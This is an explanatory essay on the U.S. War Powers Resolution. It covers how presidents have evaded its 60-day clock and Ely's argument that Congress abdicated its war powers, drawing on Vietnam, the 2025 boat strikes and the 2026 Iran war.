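# Why limits on presidential war powers failed: evasion by presidents or abdication by Congress

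## What the War Powers Resolution requires

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to stop U.S. presidents from fighting wars it had not approved. The statute requires the president to consult Congress before sending troops into fighting, to report to Congress within 48 hours of doing so, and to end the fighting after 60 days unless Congress has authorized it. Presidents of both parties have nonetheless continued military operations past the 60 days without a vote of approval. Some scholars blame the presidents and others blame Congress, and much of the argument is about details of the statute, such as what starts the deadline and who has to vote for what.

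### Who decides on war

The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund the armed forces, and it makes the president their commander. The first full draft, written in 1787, gave Congress the power to "make" war. As Ruhl (2026) recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, James Madison persuaded the other delegates to change "make" to "declare" so that a president could repel a sudden attack without waiting for a vote. Only one delegate, Pierce Butler of South Carolina, thought the president should have the power to start a war.

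The Constitution does not settle who may order military action that goes beyond repelling an attack but falls short of a declared war, and presidents ordered much action of this kind during the Vietnam War. In the decade after Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution in 1964, U.S. forces fought in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Many legislators thought they did so "without valid congressional authorization", a phrase quoted in *War Powers Resolution* (2025), the Congressional Research Service's guide to the statute's procedures. The bombing of Cambodia was still in dispute in 1973, when Congress passed the War Powers Resolution. President Richard Nixon vetoed the bill, objecting among other things to its 60-day limit, but Congress overrode the veto on 7 November 1973 with the required two-thirds vote in each chamber.

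In section 2(c) of the resolution, Congress stated its view that a president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, with specific statutory authorization, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. Executive branch lawyers claim a much wider power. The sections that follow impose the actual duties.

### Consultation and the 48-hour report

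Section 3 requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and regularly afterwards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee explained in its report on the bill that informing members would not be enough. The president had to take part in person and ask for their advice while the decision was still open. The law does not include these conditions, and a president who skips the consultation faces no statutory consequence.

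When Congress has not declared war, section 4 requires the president to write to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours if U.S. forces enter hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The same duty applies if combat-equipped forces enter a foreign country or substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already there. The letter must state the circumstances, the legal authority for the deployment, and its likely scope and duration.

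Only the first of these situations, actual or imminent hostilities under section 4(a)(1), starts the 60-day clock. A president who moves combat-equipped troops into a peaceful country must report to Congress but faces no deadline to withdraw them. The deadline therefore depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which the statute does not define. The House committee preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was broader. In a passage that Just Security quotes in *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the committee wrote that "hostilities" covered a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". Again, this explanation appeared in the committee's report but not in the statute. Executive branch lawyers have used a narrower interpretation since 1975.

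In 2023 Congress added a separate requirement, codified alongside the original ones, that the president report within 48 hours any attack or hostilities involving U.S. forces, even when the forces were only defending themselves. This report does not start the 60-day clock for withdrawing forces.

### The 60-day clock

Section 5(b) requires the president to end the use of force within 60 calendar days after submitting the section 4(a)(1) report or after the date the report was due, whichever is earlier. This requirement does not apply if Congress declares war, passes a specific authorization, extends the period by law, or is physically unable to meet because of an armed attack on the United States.

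The president can add up to 30 days by certifying to Congress in writing that the safety of the troops requires more time while they withdraw. The president does not have to ask for these days, but they are only for withdrawal, so a president who intends to keep fighting is not entitled to them. News reports tend to oversimplify this. For example, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (PBS, 2026) described a limit of 90 days "if the president asks for an extension".

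What makes the clock unusual is that Congress does not have to do anything. If nobody votes, the war is supposed to stop.

In the 2026 war with Iran, U.S. forces began their strikes on 28 February, as President Donald Trump (2026) confirmed in a later letter to Congress, and the administration filed its report on 2 March. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) gives the cut-off as 1 May, 60 days after the report. The extra 30 days would have moved it to 31 May, but the administration does not appear to have used the extension. Filing later would not have moved the deadline, since the clock starts when the report is due. Without the extension, a president therefore has at most 62 days before the deadline, the two allowed for reporting and the 60 that follow.

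Section 6 sets deadlines for Congress within those 60 days. A bill to authorize the fighting moves on a fast track if a member introduces it at least 30 days before the clock runs out, which in this case meant by 1 April. The committee in the first chamber would then have had until 7 April to send it to the floor, and the committee in the second chamber until 17 April. A conference committee, which reconciles the two versions, would have had until 27 April, leaving both chambers time to finish by 1 May. Congress evidently expected a vote on every war when it passed the statute, but either chamber can vote to set most of these deadlines aside. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has never used the section 6 procedure in full. When it has authorized wars, it has usually moved faster and by other routes.

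Under section 8(d), the War Powers Resolution gives the president no authority that he would otherwise lack. The Congressional Research Service observes in *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) that this provision and section 2(c) are hard to reconcile with the common misreading of the clock as permission to fight anyone for 60 days. Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, made a similar argument at a seminar for congressional staff that Brookings summarized in *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026). She argued that the date that mattered was 28 February, when the president should have sought authorization, and that the clock is a backstop for presidents who fail to do so.

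### Removal by resolution, and what counts as authorization

Under section 5(c), Congress can order U.S. forces out of unauthorized hostilities abroad at any time, without waiting for the clock to run out. It does so by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which does not go to the president. Section 7 gives such a resolution a fast track in both chambers, with 15 days in committee and a floor vote within three days after that. Under this design, a simple majority in each chamber could end a war that Congress had not approved.

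Both the clock and the removal power apply only to wars that Congress has not authorized. Under section 8(a), a law counts as authorization only if it specifically authorizes sending forces into hostilities and declares that it is meant as authorization under the War Powers Resolution. This applies even to laws that provide money, and a treaty needs a further law in those terms. A president therefore cannot cite the defense budget as consent, which protects Congress's power to decide. But the rule also lets members vote to fund troops already in the field while denying that they approved the war.

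### Chadha and the two kinds of resolution

Most lawyers think the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for section 5(c) in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), ten years after the War Powers Resolution passed. The case concerned an immigration statute that let a single chamber of Congress cancel the executive branch's decision to suspend a person's deportation. The Court held that Congress can impose new legal obligations only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president to sign or veto. Section 5(c) relies on a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president.

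Not everyone accepts that *Chadha* applies to section 5(c). The law professor Michael Glennon has argued that the Court could distinguish the two, because Congress uses a power the Constitution expressly gives it when it orders troops home, whereas in *Chadha* it had delegated to the executive the decision about who could stay in the country. Just Security sets out Glennon's argument in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, but doubts that the present Court would adopt it soon. Demand Progress's *Civil Society Letter on H.Con.Res.86 enforcement* (2026) lists the constitutional scholars John Hart Ely and Louis Fisher among those who thought resolutions under section 5(c) were binding. The White House maintains that they lack the force of law. As of July 2026, no court had struck down section 5(c).

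The clock is more legally secure because it is part of an ordinary statute that went to the president, and it takes effect without a later resolution. In 1980 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, accepted that Congress may place a 60-day limit on the use of the armed forces. Trump has since revived Nixon's objection.

Later in 1983 Congress partly fixed this problem by creating a fast track, in the Senate only, for a joint resolution, which both chambers must pass. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to act on the resolution. After that any senator can move to remove it from the committee, and a simple majority can then bring it to the floor and pass it after no more than ten hours of debate. This is a real advantage, because ending debate on a bill ordinarily takes 60 of the 100 senators. But the president can veto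 the resolution, and Congress must then override the veto for it to become law.

The House has no fast track for joint resolutions. Its leaders largely control what reaches the floor, so a joint resolution they dislike may never get a vote. Concurrent resolutions still have the fast track created in 1973. Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that this is why opponents of a war who cannot count on the House leadership force votes there on concurrent resolutions, while senators prefer joint ones.

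| | Concurrent resolution | Joint resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the president? | No | Yes, and the president can veto it |
| Force of law? | Most lawyers think not, since *Chadha* | Yes, once the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto |
| Fast track in the House? | Yes | No |
| Fast track in the Senate? | Yes in the text, with almost no practice behind it | Yes, since 1983 |

On 23 June 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House concurrent resolution directing the president to remove U.S. forces from hostilities with Iran (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was the first that both chambers had passed under section 5(c), and Trump did not comply with it.

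Each chamber can also change its fast-track procedures on its own, because they are internal rules even though they are written into a statute. The House has voted several times to switch off the procedure for a particular resolution or country. In 2025 it decided that days its calendar lists as "district work periods", when members are at home, would not count toward the deadlines for a concurrent resolution.

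### What counts as failure

The Resolution sets no penalty for missing the 60-day deadline and does not automatically cut off money. Courts have dismissed earlier suits over the deadline without deciding whether the president broke the law. In a case now under way, the group NIAC Action sued in September 2026 to have the Iran war declared unconstitutional, as Hurowitz (2026) reported in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*. Anderson thinks the main thing holding a president to the deadline is the president's own sense of a duty to obey the law.

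The statute has not failed entirely. Most presidents file most of the reports, and many operations end long before the deadline. New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security has compiled the unclassified reports. Nearly 40 of them dealt with hostilities and described the aim as answering a threat or protecting or rescuing people, and 30 of those covered operations that finished within a day or two. Finishing before the deadline does not establish that the president had the right to start an operation.

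Failure here means that a war continues past the deadline without authorization. Critics have accused the Reagan administration of this over Lebanon and the Persian Gulf, the Clinton administration over Kosovo, the Obama administration over Libya, and the Biden administration over Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Each administration replied that the deadline did not apply to its forces' actions, so the list of failures is open to dispute. The Iran war belongs on the list by any ordinary reading. Trump was still pursuing it in late November 2026, according to *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson 2026), and Congress had not authorized it.

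According to the evasion view, the limits failed mainly because presidents reinterpreted, sidestepped or defied them. Ely and Fisher argued for the abdication view, that the limits failed mainly because legislators preferred to avoid blame for war by not deciding on it.

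## The view that presidents evaded the law

The best-known account of why presidents get their way in war comes from Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who has served four presidents. Koh set it out in a 1988 article, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which a Reagan administration official diverted money from arms sales to Iran to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He followed it with a 1990 book, in which two chapters share the title *Why the President Almost Always Wins in Foreign Affairs*. In a 2024 restatement quoted by Dickinson (2026), Koh says that presidents take the initiative and read laws that Congress passed to restrain them as permission to act, that Congress has "continually acquiesced in what presidents have done", and that courts either refuse to hear challenges or rule for the president.

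The evasion view holds that the limits failed mainly because of what presidents and their lawyers did. In *The 21st Century National Security Constitution*, Koh (2023) instead blames the way the incentives of all three branches reinforce each other, "not the motives of any single branch". Tess Bridgeman and Brian Finucane, former executive branch lawyers who write for Just Security, blame presidents more. So does Ruhl, who argues that the presidency has "effectively usurped" Congress's power to declare war, though he adds that silence from Congress and the courts made this possible. None of them thinks presidents alone caused the limits to fail, but the evasion view requires only that the War Powers Resolution would have stopped some wars at day 60 if presidents had read it the way Congress meant it.

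### How a president stops the clock

The 60-day clock runs only if the president has introduced U.S. forces into hostilities and, on the executive branch's reading, only while those hostilities last. Executive branch lawyers have found grounds to argue that each part of this test was not met.

The easiest method is to write the 48-hour report vaguely. Citing section 4(a)(1) would start the clock, so presidents tend to say they are reporting "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution, without naming a subsection. If the fighting continues, their lawyers can argue that the report covered only a deployment of combat-equipped troops, which has no deadline. Anderson points out that the first report on the 2026 Iran war used this wording. Legally, the clock starts once the report is due, whatever the president wrote, but vague wording works because nobody outside the executive branch rules on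 which report was due. Anderson said on a Lawfare podcast in 2026 that the executive branch's view of the statute is the only one that matters right now.

Lawyers can also define "hostilities" narrowly. In 1975 the State and Defense Departments told Congress that the word meant U.S. units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces", and that imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to U.S. forces from hostile fire. The House committee behind the law had wanted the word to cover a standoff in which nobody had fired. The Pentagon repeated the 1975 definition in 2018.

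Both halves of the 1975 definition depend on danger to Americans. Pilots who bomb people unable to shoot back are arguably not exchanging fire, so the statute covers less as weapons make their crews safer. Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, made a related argument to Congress about Libya in 2011 and still thinks it was correct. The same year, the Pentagon suggested that cyber operations might fall outside the law because they might not put personnel in the area of hostilities.

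Bridgeman and Finucane think the 1975 reading is bad law. It came from the executive branch, which had tried to veto the statute, and they see no reason to prefer it to the explanation Congress gave before the statute passed. They concede that Congress would have a much stronger case if it had put its definition in the text.

Another method is to split one conflict into many, which Finucane calls "salami-slicing". Suppose U.S. forces strike a militia on 1 March, 15 April and 1 June. If this is a single conflict, the president has to stop by 2 May. If each strike is a separate episode, the hostilities end the day they begin, and the clock stops long before day 60.

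The Reagan administration was the first to avoid the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit by treating a long conflict as a series of separate clashes. U.S. and Iranian forces fought in the Persian Gulf over at least ten months in 1987 and 1988, and the administration sent Congress a report after each clash, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed. The United States later argued the opposite before the International Court of Justice, asking it to weigh the whole "recurring pattern of attacks" by Iran when judging whether the U.S. use of force had been proportionate. In 1993 the Clinton administration told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" in Somalia did not use up the 60 days. In August and September 2014 the Obama administration filed reports almost weekly on its air strikes against the Islamic State. It then changed course and claimed that Congress had already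 authorized the campaign in 2001, when it approved force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks.

The Biden administration again split one conflict into separate incidents. Between October 2023 and January 2024, it filed a series of reports on strikes against Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria, treating each strike as a discrete response to an attack on U.S. troops, even though the militias and the dispute were the same throughout.

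The Biden administration also argued that its operations against the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, were defensive. This argument depends on the word "introduced". If U.S. forces are attacked while lawfully present and acting lawfully, then on this theory the attacker caused the hostilities and the president did not introduce the forces into them. Under it, the clock does not start even if the forces shoot back for months. Earlier administrations had made a similar argument about escorting tankers in the Gulf.

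This argument has some merit, since a ship's captain under missile attack cannot wait for Congress to vote. But the president chooses where to send the ship. According to Just Security, William Barr, then deputy attorney general, offered President George H. W. Bush a "bootstrap" theory before the 1991 Gulf War, under which putting troops in harm's way would give the president authority to fight in self-defense.

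Finally, a president can argue that the statute is unconstitutional, though presidents seldom rely on this argument formally. In 1993 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 60-day limit would be constitutional in most circumstances, and in 2011 Koh told Congress that the Obama administration was not challenging the law. On 1 May 2026 Trump said that a duty to seek authorization after 60 days would be "totally unconstitutional", but his letter to Congress that day relied on a ceasefire instead.

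Anderson argues that presidents evade the deadline because openly defying it is riskier. A president who admits that the clock applies and ignores it must publicly defend a very broad claim of power, and he gives a court a clearer case. If he says instead that the clock is not running, he can claim to obey the law. To keep that claim plausible, administrations have adjusted the pace and scope of their operations, so even an evaded deadline has some effect. An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that the statute has constrained presidents in ways that people often overlook.

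These arguments concern the deadline, but executive branch lawyers have a separate one about whether the president may start an operation at all. According to Ruhl, the Office of Legal Counsel has asked since 2011 whether an operation serves an important national interest and whether it is small enough not to count as "war" in the constitutional sense. The office admitted in 2018 that its list of interests leaves the president "a great deal of discretion". The size test again depends largely on danger to Americans, specifically whether U.S. troops face serious risk over a substantial period. Of the 105 reports that presidents filed from 1973 to 2019, Ruhl counts 38 that described actual or imminent hostilities. In 34 of those, the president cited only his own constitutional powers as authority.

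### The boat strikes of 2025

The strikes on suspected drug boats show how the arguments work together over a full 60 days.

On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration announced that U.S. forces had attacked a boat off the coast of Venezuela. It called the people aboard drug traffickers and an "immediate threat to the United States". It then reported the strike to Congress. Bridgeman and Finucane argue that this report can only have been about hostilities. The other grounds for a report did not apply, because no combat-equipped troops had entered a foreign country or reinforced a force already there.

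A few weeks later, Ruhl recounts, the administration made a much broader claim in a confidential report to Congress. It said that the United States was in a formal "armed conflict" with drug cartels, that their smuggling amounted to an armed attack on the country, and that the strikes were therefore self-defense. It also described the strikes as part of a continuing conflict, which made it awkward to argue later that each one was a separate episode with its own time limit.

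Ruhl puts the end of the 60 days at 4 November. In late October Trump said that he did not plan to ask for a declaration of war: "we're just going to kill people." As the deadline arrived, the Office of Legal Counsel told a small group of lawmakers that the War Powers Resolution did not apply because the strikes were not hostilities. An unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that the reasoning was that the statute covers operations that endanger U.S. service members. Drones launched from ships had carried out most of these strikes, and the ships were too far away for anyone on the boats to hit back.

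The administration claimed in early October that the United States was in an armed conflict and in early November that it was not in hostilities. These claims contradict each other if "hostilities" is the broader term, as the House committee intended. The administration's best defense is the 1975 definition, which seems to require that someone shoot at Americans. But under that definition, it is hard to see why the first strike needed a report, since it put Americans in no more danger than the later ones.

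The strikes continued after day 60. On 6 November the Senate rejected a bipartisan joint resolution to end military operations against Venezuela. Ruhl cites a running count of 64 strikes and 210 people killed by June 2026.

The campaign also grew. On 3 January 2026 U.S. forces entered Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the plan in an opinion dated 23 December that described it as "a law enforcement operation" with military support. The opinion relied in part on assurances that the administration had no plans for a sustained operation. On the day of the raid Trump told reporters that he had been ready to order a second, much larger attack.

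### Why a willing Congress might still lose

The argument so far shows that presidents evaded the law. To show that the law failed because of evasion, proponents of this view must also show that Congress could not easily have stopped a war even if it had wanted to.

People who hold this view start with the fact that the president acts first. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, borrows the law professor Charles Black's point that the Constitution gives Congress most of the listed powers over foreign affairs. But Congress has two chambers whose members answer to different places, which makes it bad at taking the initiative, while the presidency is designed almost entirely for that. Koh adds that the public, allies and the press all demand action in a crisis and punish a president who does nothing. Officials learn that it is quicker to act and ask forgiveness afterward.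 The duty to consult has not changed this, because presidents have routinely treated it as a duty to inform Congress after giving the order.

The president also controls most of what Congress knows. The legal opinion behind the boat strikes is classified and reportedly includes a secret list of cartels that the president may attack. In 2011 the Obama administration published its Libya opinion within two weeks, but it did so by choice. After the 48-hour report, the statute requires no further report until the clock has run out, unless Congress asks for more. Members who wanted to test the claim of self-defense against the cartels had to rely largely on press leaks.

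Once the president's lawyers declare that the law's time limit does not apply, the war no longer stops by default. To end it, Congress has to pass a joint resolution, in practice over a veto, which 34 senators can sustain if all 100 vote. Just Security calls this a complete inversion of the Constitution, because a majority is required to start a war but stopping one now in practice takes two-thirds. Congress has twice passed such resolutions, to end U.S. involvement in Yemen's civil war in 2019 and hostilities with Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed both.

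Speed and secrecy explain how presidents get into wars much better than how they stay in them, because by day 60 Congress has had two months to organize a response. In a long war, the main obstacle for Congress is the veto, which comes from the Constitution and not from any president. Still, Congress would not need to override a veto if the president accepted that the 60-day limit had expired, so the veto matters because the president has first evaded the law.

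### Reforms aimed at presidents

If evasion is the problem, the remedy is a statute that is harder to evade. The National Security Powers Act in the Senate and the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act in the House, both bipartisan bills from the Biden years, were meant to do this. Both would define "hostilities" and what it means to introduce forces into them. Ruhl would also have Congress specify when the clock starts, so that a president could not restart it by filing another report.

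An automatic funding cut-off is a more important change than a definition, because a definition alone would give lawyers new wording to dispute. Under both bills, money for an unauthorized operation would stop when the time limit expired, without a vote. The Antideficiency Act already makes it illegal for officials to spend more than Congress has provided for a purpose, so an officer or budget official who kept the operation going would face personal legal trouble, which is not a risk under the present deadline. Cutting off money has worked before, when funding bans that Congress began to enact in 1973 forced the Nixon administration to stop bombing Cambodia.

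The bills would also cut the 60-day limit to 20 days. Just Security calls even 20 days generous for real emergencies. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and authorized force three days after the September 11 attacks.

Access to courts is harder to arrange. Judges have dismissed war powers suits because they raised political questions or because the plaintiff lacked standing, which requires a concrete personal injury. Anderson notes that the Supreme Court weakened the political question argument in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) when it held that courts must decide whether a president has violated a statute. The decision did not change the rules on standing, and the Court generally does not let individual legislators sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. The House bill would make judicial review more likely. Ruhl proposes giving every member of Congress a right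 to sue and requiring courts to hear the cases quickly. Congress can loosen the rules on standing only so far because some of them come from the Constitution.

Koh would also make changes inside the government, such as creating a central source of foreign affairs expertise and legal advice for Congress, so that members need not rely on the executive branch's interpretation of the law. Jack Goldsmith, a research assistant on Koh's 1990 book, disagrees with him about restraining presidents on war powers. Goldsmith (2024) reviewed the book's successor in *Presidential Unilateralism Is Bad. But Not for War Powers*.

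A president would have to sign each of these statutory reforms, or Congress would have to override a veto. Bridgeman and Finucane admit that the broader ones are unlikely to pass while Trump is in office.

### The objection that Congress lets it happen

Critics reply that evasion works only because Congress tolerates it. The executive branch announced its definition of hostilities in a 1975 letter to Congress, and in the half century since, Congress has not written a different one into the statute. Congress also left other gaps knowingly. In 1973 it rejected Senator Thomas Eagleton's amendment to cover anyone fighting under U.S. direction, including private contractors and the CIA, which carried out a drone strike on a port facility in Venezuela in December 2025.

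Each war that Congress tolerates also makes the next evasion easier to defend, because executive branch lawyers treat past practice as evidence of what the Constitution allows. When the Justice Department defended the 1970 incursion into Cambodia, it cited Congress's acquiescence in the Korean War as "strong evidence" that President Harry Truman had acted properly. On this account, the lawyers' arguments matter less than they seem to, because a president can get away with a weak argument when nobody with power over him intends to test it.

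Defenders of the evasion view can reasonably reply with Ruhl's argument that silence is not consent. Members of Congress may decline to end a war for reasons other than approving of it. During the Kosovo war in 1999, Representative Henry Hyde opposed a withdrawal bill because he thought leaving would damage NATO and worsen a humanitarian crisis. By acting first, a president changes the question from whether to start a war to whether to abandon one, and some members who would have voted against starting it will also vote against abandoning it. The clock was supposed to protect Congress from this by taking effect without a vote, so it seems odd to blame Congress for not voting. When majorities in both chambers did vote to stop a war, in 2019, 2020 and 2026, the president vetoed the measure or ignored it.

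That explanation fits the cases where Congress tried to act, but it fits the boat strikes less well. Two days after the deadline, senators had a resolution to vote on, and many lawyers found the administration's argument weak. Ruhl is right that passing the resolution would probably have had no immediate effect, since the House was not meeting during a government shutdown and Trump would have vetoed it. But it failed in the Senate, where it needed only a simple majority.

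## The view that Congress chose to avoid responsibility

John Hart Ely, a constitutional lawyer at Stanford, argued in *War and Responsibility* (1993) that it is too simple to accuse presidents of usurping the war power. Presidents during the Cold War did want it, but Congress "ceded the ground without a fight". Ely called accountability "pretty frightening stuff", and he argued that members of Congress gained by giving up the decision because voters could not easily blame them if a war went badly. The Senate fit this argument in November 2025, when it passed up a chance to object to the boat strikes.

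Ely drew most of his evidence from Vietnam, a hard case for his argument because many Americans remember it as a war that presidents entered by lying.

### How Congress approved Vietnam and denied it

In August 1964, after reports of two North Vietnamese attacks on U.S. ships, Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution. It approved "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on U.S. forces and prevent further aggression. No one in the House and only two senators voted against it. The second attack probably never happened, as Louis Fisher (2000) recounts in *War and Spending Prerogatives*, and members later said the administration had tricked them.

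Ely did not accept this excuse. He found that at least some members plainly understood how much power they were granting, according to Philip Bobbitt's *War Powers* (1994), a long review that largely accepts Ely's history but disputes his legal argument. Congress also did not check the administration's story for itself. According to Fisher, one House member told colleagues that the committee had worried about giving away Congress's powers, and that the executive branch had assured it that this was not happening.

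Deception in 1964 also cannot explain Congress's later votes. In May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson asked for an extra $700 million for the war. He told members that anyone who supported the request was "voting to persist in our effort to halt Communist aggression". Congress approved the money, but Senator Albert Gore Sr. said his vote did not mean he approved of escalating the war or sending combat troops. By then combat troops had been in Vietnam for two months and a major bombing campaign was under way, and Ely asked what Gore thought he was voting for.

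The same thing happened on a larger scale the next year. On 1 March 1966 Congress approved another $4.8 billion by 393 votes to 4 in the House and 93 to 2 in the Senate. Senator Wayne Morse had moved to end the war, and the Senate set his motion aside by 92 votes to 5. Senator Joseph Clark voted against Morse and for the money, then explained that neither vote meant he endorsed the policy.

Many members said they opposed the war but had to keep paying for it while American soldiers were in danger. Ely thought this made no sense, because Congress could have paid for a phased withdrawal, including whatever the troops needed to protect themselves on the way out. A president could veto a bill that ordered a withdrawal but not a refusal to provide more money, so if Ely is right, Congress did not need a two-thirds majority to end the war.

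Congress repealed the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution in January 1971 but kept funding the war and extending the draft. Ely concluded that Congress was still authorizing the fighting. He thought the resolution had also covered the ground war in Cambodia, "though barely". A majority in Congress could have stopped the later bombing there before 15 August 1973 but did not, and Ely took this to mean that Congress had accepted it.

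Ely believed that most of the Vietnam War was constitutional because Congress had authorized it. He objected that members had done so in a way that let them tell voters they had not.

Fear of blame does not fully explain how members of Congress behaved. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and advised Johnson, had warned against involvement in Vietnam since the 1950s but rarely said so in public. Fisher thinks public opposition from Russell could have been decisive. The scholar he cites attributes Russell's silence to misplaced respect for the president and a poor understanding of Congress's role. By that account, Russell would have kept quiet even if voters had never punished anyone for a war.

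### The wars Ely excepted

Ely made an exception for two operations that the executive branch had hidden, because members of Congress cannot avoid a decision they do not know they face.

The United States signed an agreement that made Laos neutral, then secretly waged war there from 1962 to 1969. It paid for and trained an armed force to fight in Laos and eventually sent its own bombers. Some people defended the war by arguing that the secret was badly kept, so Congress could have investigated and stopped it. Ely rejected this defense, though he admitted that Congress was unlikely to look for wars to stop.

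The other was the bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, which the Nixon administration hid much more thoroughly. Officials falsified military records, so even a determined Congress could not have worked out what had happened. Ely thought impeachment was the right punishment for this kind of deception. According to a review in an international law journal, also titled *War and Responsibility* (1994), he wanted Congress to at least pass a resolution of censure.

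With these exceptions, Ely concedes a good deal to the evasion view. When a president hides a war, Ely blames the president. He blames Congress only for wars that members could see, which include nearly all the disputed cases since 1973.

### When silence is the safest choice

President Johnson wrote in 1972 that he had wanted Congress with him at the takeoff so that it would be with him at the landing, but "I failed to reckon with one thing: the parachute". Members who had approved the war withdrew their support when it went badly. Members take even less risk if they never vote on a war, because when the president acts alone they can praise a victory or criticize a defeat without having to predict which it will be.

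A small model makes this motive precise. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a legislator can vote for a war, vote against it or stay silent. A vote that proves right earns credit *c*, a vote that proves wrong brings blame *b*, and silence scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the war succeeds, the average payoffs are:

- voting for the war: *pc* − (1 − *p*)*b*
- voting against the war: (1 − *p*)*c* − *pb*
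- staying silent: 0

Now let *c* = 2 and *b* = 5, so that the loss from a wrong vote is larger than the gain from a right one. Voting for the war is worth 7*p* − 5, which is positive only when *p* is greater than 5/7. Voting against it is worth 2 − 7*p*, which is positive only when *p* is less than 2/7. When *p* is between 2/7 and 5/7, or about 29% and 71%, silence is the best choice.

| Chance that the war succeeds | Vote for | Vote against | Silence | Best choice |
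|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/7 | −4 | +1 | 0 | Vote against |
| 1/2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Silence |
| 6/7 | +1 | −4 | 0 | Vote for |

In general, silence is a legislator's best option when *p* lies between *c*/(*b* + *c*) and *b*/(*b* + *c*). This range exists only if *b* is larger than *c*, meaning that legislators expect voters to punish a bad war vote more than they reward a good one. Testing whether voters do this requires election data.

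According to the model, members will vote for wars that look sure to succeed, vote against wars that look lost, and avoid voting on doubtful ones, even though debate would be most useful for those.

Some of the record fits this view. The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution seemed to approve a limited response to an attack, and almost every member of Congress voted for it. In 1975, as South Vietnam collapsed, Congress refused the Ford administration's requests for more money. In 1993, after a humanitarian mission in Somalia turned bloody, Congress banned spending on U.S. military operations there after 31 March 1994 unless the president obtained its authorization.

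The middle years of Vietnam fit the model less well because Congress was far from silent. The journalist Stanley Karnow counted 113 recorded votes on proposals related to the war between July 1966 and July 1973. The model fits these years only if a vote to fund the war, followed by a speech disowning it, counts as a kind of silence. That seems fair for Gore and Clark, whose speeches look like attempts to keep their score at zero. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can reclassify any vote that contradicts it as evasive.

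The 1991 Gulf War is a cleaner test of Ely's view, and it fits that view less well. Members of Congress disagreed sharply about whether to fight, but they still held a clear vote. Ely answered that President George H. W. Bush had to ask them for it.

Under this model, legislators might also welcome a president's evasion of the 60-day clock. While the clock is running, the war must end if Congress does nothing, so members share responsibility for what happens next. Once the president's lawyers announce that the clock is not running, members can stay silent without ending the war or sharing that responsibility. The two views are therefore less opposed than they look, because evasion by the president makes it easier for Congress to abdicate.

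### Ely's remedy: make the courts start the clock

Ely compared Congress in 1973 to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Members knew that they would want to avoid the next decision about war, so they passed a law meant to force them to make it. But presidents avoided filing the kind of report that starts the law's time limit on military action, and Congress could have amended the law to close this gap but did not.

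Ely wanted judges to play the part of the crew that refused to untie Ulysses. His earlier book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) had argued that courts should keep the democratic process working and leave most policy choices to elected officials. He applied the same idea to war. A judge would decide only whether U.S. forces were in hostilities, not whether the war was wise. If they were, the clock would start, and the decision whether to fight would go back to Congress.

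Ely drafted a Combat Authorization Act to replace the War Powers Resolution. It would require the president to seek specific authorization, cut off money for any deployment that went ahead without it, and provide for judicial review. Bobbitt remarks that any reluctant army private could enforce such a law, whatever Congress and the president wanted.

In the model, this adds a penalty for silence. If the penalty were more than 1.5 points in the example above, silence would never be a legislator's best choice, however doubtful the war.

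The obvious objection is that judges have refused this role. Peter Coffman (1995) notes in *Power and Duty*, another review of Ely's book, that courts have relied not only on political questions and standing but also on "ripeness", dismissing a dispute as not yet ready for a judge to decide. During the Reagan years, members of Congress sued four times, over El Salvador, Grenada, Nicaragua and the Persian Gulf. According to Fisher, the courts replied each time that Congress would first have to use its own powers to confront the president.

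In 1990 Representative Ron Dellums sued to stop President Bush from attacking Iraq without congressional authorization. Judge Harold Greene rejected the Justice Department's claim that a president could decide for himself whether an attack counted as war. But he held that the case was not ripe, partly because Congress as a whole had not confronted Bush. Ely turned to the courts because Congress would not stand up to the president, but the courts would not act until it did.

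A statute could break this cycle by telling judges to hear these cases and giving them a narrow question to answer, but Congress would have to pass it. Lori Damrosch (1995), in *Constitutional Control over War Powers*, notes that Ely had titled an earlier article *Suppose Congress Wanted a War Powers Act that Worked*, and that by 1988 it was already clear that Congress did not want one. The leading proposal at the time would have loosened the law to match what presidents did.

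There is still some hope for Ely's plan, because in peacetime members can vote for a general rule without taking a position on any particular war, and Congress did pass the 1973 law over a veto. But members might then take credit for a strong law while leaving themselves a way out of it, which is roughly what Fisher thinks happened in 1973.

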